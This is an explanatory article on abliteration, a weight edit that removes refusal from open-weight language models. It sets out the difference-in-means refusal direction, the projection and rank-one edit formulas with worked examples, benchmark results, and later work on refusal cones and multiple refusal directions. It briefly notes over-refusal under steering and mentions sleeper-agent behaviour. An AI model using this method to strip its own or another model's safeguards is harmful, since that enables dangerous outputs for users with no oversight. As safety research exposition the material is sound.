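# Removing refusal from open-weight language models by editing their weights (abliteration)

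## Open weights and trained refusal

Abliteration removes a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests by editing its weights directly, without further training. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns input text into output text. The technique is based on a finding from 2024, and free tools now automate it. It applies to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

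The language models most people know are closed. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights behind ChatGPT and Claude on servers they control, and users send text to those servers and get text back. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published the weights of many of their models, and OpenAI did the same in 2025 for two models called gpt-oss. The press often calls such models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses the term "open-weight" instead, because most developers keep the training data and training code to themselves. The best open models are only several months behind the best closed ones in ability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

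### What the download contains

The smaller gpt-oss model, for example, has 20.9 billion weights in a 12.8-gibibyte file, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have.

When someone asks this model how to sharpen a kitchen knife, the software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a list of 2,880 numbers for each token. The lists pass through 24 layers. Each layer uses its own weights to calculate an adjustment from the lists, then adds it to them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each of the 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary. The software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

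An activation is the list of numbers a model produces at a given layer for a given piece of text. The model computes new activations for each text it processes, using the same weights every time.

Engineers call the running list that every layer reads from and adds to the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper behind abliteration, write one layer as two additions:

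$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_{1:i}), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list for the $i$-th token. The first addition, attention, brings in information from that token and the ones before it ($x_{1:i}$). The second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's list separately. With three numbers in place of 2,880, a layer might take the list (2, 0, 1), calculate the adjustment (0.5, −1, 0) and pass on (2.5, −1, 1). Because each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, a signal that an early layer writes into the stream stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Anyone who has the model file can read the stream, alter it, or change the weights that write to it.

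### Knowledge first, refusal later

Developers build a model in stages, and the order goes some way towards explaining why refusal can come out separately from the rest.

Pretraining comes first. The model works through an enormous body of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights after errors to make later predictions slightly better. This stage takes the most computing. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years for a single chip. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and that developers then have great difficulty removing it.

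Post-training then turns the model into a usable assistant. Much of it is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. Models also learn to refuse at this stage. OpenAI used post-training to teach the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of content and to keep refusing when users try to persuade them to comply.

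An observer can therefore learn little from a refusal about what the model is able to write. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports scores from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that rates models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse a terrorist's requests. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and an abliterated copy scored about 3. Abliteration adds no new facts about attacks to a model, so the copy must have either learned what it wrote in earlier training or made it up. The benchmark cannot distinguish between the two, because it measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer.

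### Which safeguards survive the download

Trained refusal is only one way to keep a model from giving users dangerous answers. A provider can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, monitor accounts for signs of misuse, and block users who misuse the model. The model may also be unable to answer because its developer left the relevant material out of the training data.

On a provider's own servers, all of these can operate together. On someone else's computer, the provider's filters and monitoring are gone because they were never part of the weights. OpenAI acknowledges in the gpt-oss card that some developers will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections around its hosted models. A provider can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model.

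A provider that releases a model's weights also can't withdraw them later. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote and whose downloaded copies OpenAI cannot retrieve. Hosting sites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

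Trained refusal is stored in a model's weights, so it remains when someone downloads them. A person who downloads gpt-oss and asks it for something forbidden will usually get a refusal, just as on a hosted service. But the refusal is meant to restrain that person, who now has practical control of the file that contains it.

Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data also protects a model after its weights are released, and it is harder to undo than trained refusal. OpenAI filtered the gpt-oss pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. They also describe safety training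 as the only mitigation that still applies after release, which is too strong, since they elsewhere rank data filtering among the most durable defences available. The claim makes more sense if it covers only protections that act on a model's behaviour.

Data filtering also has gaps. A user can supply the missing information at the time of use, through a search tool or a document, and a model that reasons well may be able to use it. Results also depend on how developers filter the data. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has sharply reduced some models' knowledge of biological risks, but they also cite a test by Wallace and colleagues in which one version of filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss.

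### Abliteration and its neighbours

The word "abliteration" plays on "ablation", the machine-learning term for removing a component of a system. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) defines it narrowly as altering a model's weight matrices so that their outputs no longer have a component along a refusal direction, a direction in activation space that carries the signal to refuse. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) uses a wider definition that covers any weight edit that removes refusal without fine-tuning. The wider definition is more useful now because one current method searches for a change to each chosen weight matrix that makes the model's internal response to harmful requests resemble its response to harmless ones, without looking for a refusal direction. Young counts this as abliteration because it needs no end-to-end gradient training, though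 the method is fairly close to fine-tuning.

People have several other ways round a refusal, and news coverage tends to run them together.

| Method | What changes | Lasts beyond the session | Trains the model on examples | Works on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | The text that the user sends | No | No | Yes |
| Steering | The activations, while the model runs | No | No | Not without access to its activations |
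| Fine-tuning | The weights, through training | Yes | Yes | Only where the provider offers fine-tuning |
| Abliteration | The weights, through a direct edit | Yes | No | No |

A jailbreak prompt is wording that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions requests written as poems. The prompt does not change the model, so the next user who asks plainly is still refused. Once a jailbreak becomes known, providers of closed models can also retrain the model or add a filter. Usage of the term varies, however, and Arditi and colleagues call their own weight edit a "white-box jailbreak", where "white-box" means that the attacker can see and alter the model's internals.

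Steering is the technique closest to abliteration. Someone running the model adds a chosen vector to its activations, or subtracts a component from them, as it processes text. The original behaviour returns when they stop. Arditi and colleagues first tested removing refusal this way, then showed mathematically that a suitable edit to the weights has the same effect. Unlike steering, the edit is permanent. It produces an ordinary model file that its maker can upload, and others can use it without special software or any knowledge of how it was made. Tse and colleagues worry about this division of labour, in which a skilled team strips the safeguards once and ordinary users download the result.

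The label also doesn't guarantee a particular outcome. Young measured the refusals that remained after editing and found that they varied with the model and the method, although CBS News describes abliterated models as completely stripped of their guardrails. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, told CBS News that research shows "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful", because a model's refusals can also block helpful uses.

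Removing refusal from an open model was already cheap before abliteration existed. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2-Chat models for less than $200 on a single graphics processor. Their version of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, refused about 1% of requests on two refusal tests and kept its performance on two general benchmarks. Other experiments from that time, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews, produced similar results with roughly a hundred examples and showed that even fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safety training. One team removed a closed model's protections through its provider's paid fine-tuning service.

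The fine-tuning used in 2023 to remove refusal required training examples, typically harmful requests with compliant answers, and enough skill to run the training. Abliteration needs neither the answers nor the training run.

### Three claims about the edit

Three claims about abliteration come up again and again, and each is looser than it sounds.

Arditi and colleagues say their method requires neither gradient-based optimisation nor examples of harmful completions. It does require contrast prompts, which are two sets of requests, one harmful and one harmless, whose activations can be compared. Young puts the usual number at a few hundred. Whether the edit can be said to need no training data depends on how hard the prompts are to obtain and how much the result depends on choosing them well.

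The edit may affect more than refusal, although people also say that it leaves the model otherwise unchanged. The 2024 paper reports "minimal effect on other capabilities" in the chat models of its day, but that result may not hold for newer models, which differ in design, or for later methods, which make larger changes to the weights. A model might keep its scores on general knowledge tests and still change in ways those tests do not measure.

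Some claim that nothing can prevent abliteration. Casper and colleagues accept a version of this for fine-tuning. They say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make doing so laborious. Abliteration is a more specific operation and might have more specific remedies. Truong tried one that disguises the refusal signal. It raised the refusal score after abliteration by 14.70 points on Google's Gemma-2-9B, though it made that model somewhat less useful, and by only 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining would not stop abliteration from removing refusal, but it would reduce the dangerous information that the edited model could provide.

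## How one direction in a model can control refusal

The refusal signal that Truong tried to disguise was found during a project with a different aim. In the winter of 2023–24, a small research team was looking for the "circuit" behind refusal, meaning the individual components of a chat model that work together to produce it. They found a rough outline of the circuit but couldn't learn much from it. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team's April 2024 blog post announcing the result, explains that they then switched from studying components to studying the contents of the residual stream. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later wrote that the jailbreak was Andy Arditi's fallback idea and built on partial results from the circuit search. Arditi and colleagues released the full paper in June 2024.

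An activation of 2,880 numbers specifies a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, just as two numbers specify a point on a map. Moving in one direction in that space means changing the numbers together in fixed proportions. The team hypothesized that many kinds of harmful requests push the activation in the same direction, and that once it has moved far enough that way, the model refuses, whatever the request is about.

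### The difference in means

To find the direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on contrast prompts and recorded its activations. They took the mean activation on the harmful requests and subtracted the mean on the harmless ones:

$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

Dividing $d$ by its length $\lVert d \rVert$ gives the refusal direction $r$, which points the same way as $d$ and has length one.

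Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests produce the activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), with a mean of (4, 5), and two harmless requests produce (0, 2) and (2, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The difference between the means is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product $r \cdot x$ measures how far any activation $x$ lies along $r$, and is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. It is 6.4 for the harmful mean and 1.4 for the harmless one.

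Any two requests differ in irrelevant ways, such as topic and length. Averaging over many requests tends to cancel those differences, leaving whatever consistently separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The quality of the direction therefore depends on the prompts used to compute it. If every harmful request were short and every harmless one long, $r$ would partly measure length.

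Both the averaging and the idea of a direction predate 2024. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* credits Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 extracted a "harmfulness" direction from the model Vicuna 13B and raised its refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points by adding it. Rimsky and colleagues had also found a refusal direction that changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, but they could not use it to get past refusals in free text. The new result in 2024 was an operation that turned off refusal in free text while the model still wrote sensibly.

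### Removing the direction and adding it

A difference between two averages is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that the direction causes refusal. To test whether it does, Arditi and colleagues intervened on the direction in 13 chat models from Alibaba, 01.AI, Google and Meta, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

The removal test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. The researchers erased the component along $r$ from the residual stream while each model ran. They then checked the answers for stock refusal phrases, such as an apology or a reminder that the speaker is an AI, and used a judge model, Meta's Llama Guard 2, to label each answer safe or unsafe. The two measures can disagree, because a model that replies with gibberish isn't refusing but hasn't provided anything harmful either. Without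 intervention, the models refused nearly all of the requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals in all 13 models, and the judge labelled many more answers unsafe.

In the addition test, the team gave the same models harmless instructions and added the difference vector to the stream, and the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, asked for a list of books about machine learning, declined on the grounds that the subject could be used for malicious purposes. In the two-number example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless mean (1, 1) gives (4, 5), the harmful mean. The later layers then receive an activation typical of a harmful request, and the model refuses.

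The team added the vector at only one layer, because the addition carries through to all later layers. They removed the component at every layer, because a later layer can write it back after a single removal.

The removal result indicates that these models needed the direction to refuse most of the requests, and the addition result indicates that the direction was enough to produce a refusal. Together, these results are good evidence that the direction is a cause of refusal and not merely correlated with it. They don't establish that it is the only cause, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal.

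A text-only attack provided more support. Attackers already knew that adding certain nonsensical-looking strings of characters after a harmful request can get a model to comply. Arditi and colleagues examined a small Qwen model as it processed one of these suffixes. The signal along the refusal direction shrank, and the attention components that normally contributed to it shifted from the request to the suffix. The attack therefore weakened the same signal that the edit removes. Because the team studied only one model and one suffix, this is thin evidence for suffixes in general.

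The chat models of 2024 tended to refuse with the same few phrases, so counting those phrases was a reasonable way to detect refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found this method less reliable for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

### The projection

The operation that removes the direction is a projection:

$$x' = x - r\,(r \cdot x)$$

The dot product measures how much of $x$ lies along $r$. Multiplying $r$ by that amount gives the part of $x$ to remove, and the subtraction leaves the rest.

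Take $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ = (2, 1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Two times $r$ is (1.2, 1.6), so

$$x' = (2, 1) - (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The dot product of the result with $r$ is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = 0, which confirms that the result has no component along $r$. A second projection would therefore change nothing.

The projection completely removes one direction from each activation. That is half of the available directions if an activation has two numbers, but if it has 2,880, another 2,879 perpendicular directions remain. This is why a model can still work after the projection. If it uses the remaining directions for grammar, facts and the topic of the request, it keeps that information.

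The projection also moves the two means of the contrast prompts to the same point. The harmful mean (4, 5) and the harmless mean (1, 1) both become (0.16, −0.12). This would happen with any numbers, because $r$ is defined as the direction along which the two means differ, and the projection removes that direction. Individual requests still differ in other directions, so the model can still distinguish a question about locks from a question about poetry, but it has lost the average difference between the prompts it was supposed to refuse and those it was supposed to answer.

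A cruder approach would be to subtract the whole difference vector from every activation. This would move the harmful mean to the harmless one, as intended, but it would also move the harmless mean from (1, 1) to (−2, −3), where the activations of ordinary requests never fell. Projection removes only each activation's component along $r$. In real models, that component is close to zero for most harmless prompts, so projection changes their activations little. Arditi and colleagues found that subtraction damaged the prediction of ordinary text more than projection did.

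### The same projection in the weights

The projection described so far is a form of steering. Editing the weights gives the same result by changing the matrices that produce the activations.

A component of a layer writes to the stream by multiplying a list of numbers $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adding the product, $Wh$. For example, suppose $W$ has rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and $h$ is (1, 1). Each row gives one number of the output. The first is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2 and the second is 0 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the output is (2, 1), the same $x$ as before. Steering would project this output to (0.8, −0.6) after the multiplication.

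The edit instead projects the matrix, one column at a time:

$$W' = W - r\,(r^{\top} W)$$

The symbol $r^{\top}$ is $r$ written as a row. In the example, $r^{\top}W$ is (0.6 × 2, 0.8 × 1) = (1.2, 0.8), and multiplying the column $r$ by this row gives the matrix to subtract:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.48 \\ 0.96 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.28 & -0.48 \\ -0.96 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

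The new matrix maps the input (1, 1) to (1.28 − 0.48, −0.96 + 0.36) = (0.8, −0.6), with no projection afterwards.

The same holds for every input, because

$$W'h = Wh - r\,(r^{\top} W h)$$

and the right-hand side is the projection of $Wh$. Each column of $W'$ is perpendicular to $r$, and an output is always a weighted sum of columns, so no input can make the edited matrix write anything along $r$.

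The argument for one matrix extends to the whole stream. Every state of the stream is the token's starting list plus everything the layers have written since. The projection of a sum equals the sum of the projections, so if the starting lists and all the writes have no component along $r$, the stream never acquires one. The first layer therefore receives the same input in the edited model as in the steered model, and it does the same calculation. Its write is also the same, because the edited matrix has already removed the component along $r$ that steering would remove afterwards. The next layer then receives the same input in both models, and so on up to the last. Arditi and colleagues give the full proof in an appendix. It requires the edit to cover everything that writes to the stream, and a partial edit would only approximate steering.

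In their abstract, Arditi and colleagues call this a "rank-one weight edit". This means the matrix they subtract is the product of one column and one row. In the example, both rows of the subtracted matrix are multiples of (1.2, 0.8). A matrix with 2,880 rows and 2,880 columns has about 8.3 million entries, but two lists of 2,880 numbers can specify the change. The edit usually alters nearly every entry in the matrix a little, rather than deleting a small cluster of "refusal weights".

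### Results on HarmBench

Arditi and colleagues compared the weight edit with other jailbreaks on HarmBench, a public benchmark that pairs harmful requests with a judge model, which classifies whether each answer does what was requested. On 159 requests, the edit succeeded 79.2% of the time with Qwen 7B but only 22.6% of the time with Llama-2 7B.

Most of that gap comes from the system prompt, which is text that whoever deploys a model places before the conversation. Meta's default system prompt for Llama 2 includes fairly long instructions to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, whereas Qwen's says little more than that the model is a helpful assistant. Without the system prompt, the success rate on Llama-2 7B rose to 79.9%.

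| Edited model | Success with default system prompt | Success without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |

A plausible explanation is that the edit removes the trained habit of refusing but leaves the ability to follow instructions. An edited Llama 2 no longer refuses without being told to, but it still follows the system prompt's instruction to be harmless. This offers very little protection on a downloaded model, because the person who runs the model also writes the system prompt. It matters more for interpreting the success rates, which depend on the prompt as well as the model. The difference between Llama 2 and Qwen in the left-hand column disappears in the right-hand column at 7 billion parameters and shrinks at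 the larger sizes, so the left-hand column alone is not good evidence that Meta trained refusal into Llama 2 far more deeply than Alibaba did into Qwen.

The HarmBench judge also marks an answer as a failure if it is confused, evasive or off the subject, and a 7-billion-parameter model gives many such answers even without any safety training. The 20.8% failure rate on Qwen 7B therefore doesn't measure residual refusal, which is the share of harmful requests that an edited model still declines.

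The edit is made once, while GCG, an automated attack, has to search for a new string of characters for each request. The two did about equally well on the Qwen models, but GCG did better on Llama 2 with its default system prompt.

### What the capability checks covered

The team also tested the edited models on standard benchmarks to check whether removing refusal had damaged their other abilities. These included MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). The scores barely changed. Llama-3 70B, for example, went from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU. Except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B, every edited model scored within the 99% confidence interval of the original's scores on these tests.

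The exception was TruthfulQA, on which every edited model scored lower than its original. Llama-3 70B fell from 61.8 to 59.5 and Yi 34B from 55.4 to 51.9. The test consists of questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. Arditi and colleagues point out that it includes categories such as conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models learn to refuse. Other researchers had seen a similar drop after removing refusal by fine-tuning.

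Both results fit the geometry. An algebra question produces an activation with almost no component along $r$, so the projection removes almost nothing. A question that invites the model to endorse a conspiracy theory probably produces a larger component, and the edit changes how the model handles it. By the same reasoning, a benchmark of harmless exam questions is a weak test for side effects, because it samples the behaviour that the edit is least likely to change. The paper's claim of minimal side effects is fair for what the team measured, and later researchers have looked for damage elsewhere.

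### What the direction stands for

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect on the model when someone removes or adds it. Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what it represents. It might encode harm, danger, or something that has no simple name.

Comparing harmful requests with harmless ones could not show whether the resulting direction represented harmfulness or refusal. The models refused nearly all of the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference between the two sets would include both. Later work has tried to separate them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who extracted separate directions for harmfulness and refusal and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) avoids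 part of the problem by comparing prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not.

If abliteration removed a model's ability to recognise harm, the edited model might become worse at tasks that require that ability, such as content moderation. If it removed only the step from recognising harm to refusing, the model would keep that ability and people could still use it.

The team also could not explain how a model calculates the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. They had first looked for that mechanism, but the direction let them control refusal without finding it.

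### How far the finding extends

Arditi and colleagues tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and they warn that the result may not carry over to larger models or to the proprietary systems of the time. They say their method of extracting the direction is probably not the best one, and offer the result as proof that such a direction exists. They also acknowledge that no single benchmark is a good measure of whether a model still writes coherently.

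The finding has extended to some newer models, but the warning about other models was justified. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses the same difference in means on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both newer than any model in the 2024 paper, and both removes and adds the direction to check that it behaves as expected. Young applied an edit based on the difference in means to a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model and found that it still refused 90.1% of test requests, more than the unedited model did. The method clearly failed on that model, but this one result doesn't establish whether refusal there has a more complicated structure or whether the averaging missed a direction that another method would find.

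### Why the authors call the training brittle

Arditi and colleagues conclude that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods". Their argument is roughly that much of the model's refusal depended on one signal that could be separated from its other abilities. Developers train refusal over many kinds of request, and the trained model applies it broadly, to fraud as well as to malware. Yet removing a single direction, calculated from two averages, eliminated most of this refusal and left benchmark scores nearly unchanged. One might have expected removing such a general behavior to do serious damage, because it could be tied to much of what the model knows.

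Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and looked for them in the corresponding base models, the versions that exist before post-training. Harmful and harmless requests already differed along those directions. The researchers infer that safety training attaches refusal to a distinction the model learned in pretraining, rather than creating the direction from nothing. This would help explain why refusal is so easy to remove, because training would have added a connection and left most of the model unchanged.

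*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) complicates that account. It tested whether refusal directions from base models could control refusal in the post-trained versions, had limited success, and concluded that post-training changes the direction. An earlier team had successfully transferred the direction from a chat model to a base model. The two results are compatible if pretraining supplies a rough distinction that post-training then reshapes, but the refusal direction does not come from pretraining alone.

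One can also object that this brittleness is not specific to safety training. Nanda wrote in his later comment that, even at the time, he considered it standard wisdom that most concepts in a model correspond to single directions. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* mentions a report from Anthropic that "sleeper agent" behaviour, which appears only in response to a hidden trigger, also seems to depend on a one-dimensional subspace. If many trained behaviours have this structure, people with access to the weights can remove many of them, and refusal is simply the one they most want to remove. The objection seems right about models, but it does not help developers who publish weights and rely on refusal to hold against people with access to them.

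Lermen and colleagues had already shown through fine-tuning that safety training was fragile. The 2024 team gave this as a reason for publishing, arguing that their method added no new risk because fine-tuning could already undo safety training cheaply and the base models, which had never received it, were public.

Nanda had assumed that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that a single such person would be enough to supply everybody else. "I was wrong on that one," he later wrote, "there was real demand!" By then Hugging Face hosted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, three of which had more than 100,000 downloads. He guesses that the edit spread because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. He still thinks jailbroken open models would have been available without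 the paper.

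## Whether refusal is one direction or several

People have read at least three claims into Arditi and colleagues' conclusion that refusal is "mediated by a single direction". The weakest is that removing one direction is enough to switch refusal off. A stronger claim is that a model represents refusal along only one direction. The phrase could also mean that this direction represents "refuse" rather than "this request is harmful" or something vaguer.

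Removing one direction can switch refusal off even if refusal involves several directions. The causal tests of 2024 support the claim that removing one direction is enough, at least for the 13 models in the study. They did not search for other directions or establish what that direction represents.

### Refusal cones

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of by averaging activations. They started from a random direction and adjusted it while keeping the model's weights fixed. Adding a good direction had to cause refusal, and removing it had to suppress refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests largely unchanged.

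They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. The regions they searched for were cones:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\} \setminus \{0\}$$

The vectors $b_1$ to $b_N$ have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and no $\lambda$ may be negative. If $b_1$ is (1, 0) and $b_2$ is (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8).

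The team found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller models. The team suggests that large models have more room for separate refusal directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion version.

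Removing one direction can be enough to stop refusal even if refusal occupies several, as a made-up model shows. Suppose the model adds the two numbers in an activation and refuses if the total is above 5. A harmful request produces (3, 3), so the model refuses. Removing (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), with a total of 3, and the model complies. Removing (0, 1) has the same effect, as does removing (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.48, −0.36), with a total of 0.12. But removing (0.6, −0.8), which lies outside the cone between (1, 0) and (0, 1), leaves (3.36, 2.52), with a total of 5.88, and the model still refuses.

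This model has a two-dimensional refusal cone, but its refusal is as easy to remove as that of a model with one refusal direction. If it instead refused whenever either number was above 2, removing the direction (1, 0) would leave the second number at 3, and the model would still refuse. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to how durable refusal is unless one also knows whether one signal can trigger refusal when another is missing.

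Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether their directions were really separate. Perpendicular directions look independent, because if $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, removing $v$ from an activation leaves its component along $r$ alone:

$$r \cdot (x - v\,(v \cdot x)) = r \cdot x$$

Removing one direction from an activation leaves its component along a perpendicular direction $r$ unchanged, but only at the point of removal. Later layers compute their updates from the altered activation, so they may write less along $r$. In one experiment, a direction was trained to be perpendicular to the usual difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

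They therefore set a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing one doesn't change how strongly the other appears in the activations at any of the layers examined. The team still found several directions that met this condition and suppressed refusal much better than random ones, although those found later tended to be weaker. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing more of these directions together suppressed more refusal. This is good evidence that more than one signal contributes to refusal.

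It's less clear how many separate mechanisms there are. The team trained every direction towards the same example answers, which they had produced using the difference-in-means direction, so the search may have favoured variations on the known mechanism. It could also have found directions that disrupt refusal but that a model rarely uses. To check this, the team searched for text that would weaken one of the independent directions, and found suffixes that did so and got past refusal 36% of the time. Text can therefore affect that direction, but these suffixes were optimised and may not represent ordinary text.

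### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models may also refuse requests that are not harmful, such as when they cannot see an attachment, a question is too vague, or a user asks about their childhood memories. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, four concern requests that are impossible or unclear, and one contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. They calculated a difference-in-means direction for each category and compared the directions.

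They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two directions of length one. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. On Gemma-2-9B, the directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were close, at 0.92. The directions for harmless requests that sound dangerous and for incomplete requests were nearly perpendicular, at −0.06. Most pairs fell between these values, typically at 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling error can't explain the spread, because directions from different samples of the same category had an average similarity above 0.95.

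The directions seem to reflect the reason for refusing more than the subject of the prompt. Joad and colleagues labelled the prompts by subject and found that each of the 11 categories covered many subjects, always including politics and law. They also rewrote prompts to keep the subject but draw a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests for things the model cannot do, and steered with the resulting direction, refusals that cited the model's limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewritings had small effects and two had none, so this experiment only partly supports the conclusion.

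Adding any of the 11 directions to the residual stream had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused, which complicates the case against a single direction. At the strength used for the main comparison, each direction made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of harmful requests and 93% to 100% of harmless ones. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and it is a side effect of pushing a model to refuse more.

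Differences between directions are hard to see when a model refuses almost everything, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. At one moderate strength, the direction for help with crimes produced 98% refusal and 66% over-refusal, while the direction for requests that treat the model as a person produced 95% and 38%. At twice that strength, the second direction reached 100% and 66%, almost matching the first. The directions need different strengths but produce much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, which Joad and colleagues compare to a single control knob.

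The choice of direction affected the wording of refusals. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma refused by saying that it was an AI, even when someone asked how to steal money. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it usually said that it did not understand. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the first direction most often produced an ordinary safety refusal.

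Removing directions had less uniform effects. In the test, removing a safety-derived direction from Gemma eliminated its refusals of hate speech, help with crimes and inappropriate topics. It left 34% of the refusals of incomplete requests and 45% in each of the other three categories of impossible or unclear requests, so those refusals evidently also depend on something else. A single direction derived from a mixture of categories suppressed refusal more broadly, which suggests a shared component, but the result varied greatly with the prompts used to derive it.

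Adding a direction and removing it also test different things. Adding any of the 11 directions could make Gemma refuse, but when the team removed them one at a time, ten of the removals each ended no more than 4% of its refusals. A direction can therefore be enough to cause refusal without being necessary for it. The claim that one direction can switch refusal off applies to particular directions, not to every direction related to refusal.

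Joad and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to explain the shared behaviour. These are separate networks that break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, the team ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Between 878 and 893 features, depending on the layer, were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. The team describes these shared features as a common core, with a tail of features for particular styles and subjects. The core may be smaller than this, because a list of 1,000 can include many features with little influence, and the team's steering tests used only ten per category.

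*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) also separates safety refusals from refusal in general. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, even five-dimensional subspaces did not capture the full range of general refusals. The number of directions therefore depends partly on what counts as refusal. The higher number for general refusals is little reassurance about misuse, because a model can stop refusing to help with crimes while keeping refusals that protect nobody, such as declining to transcribe a missing recording.

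### Recognising harm without refusing

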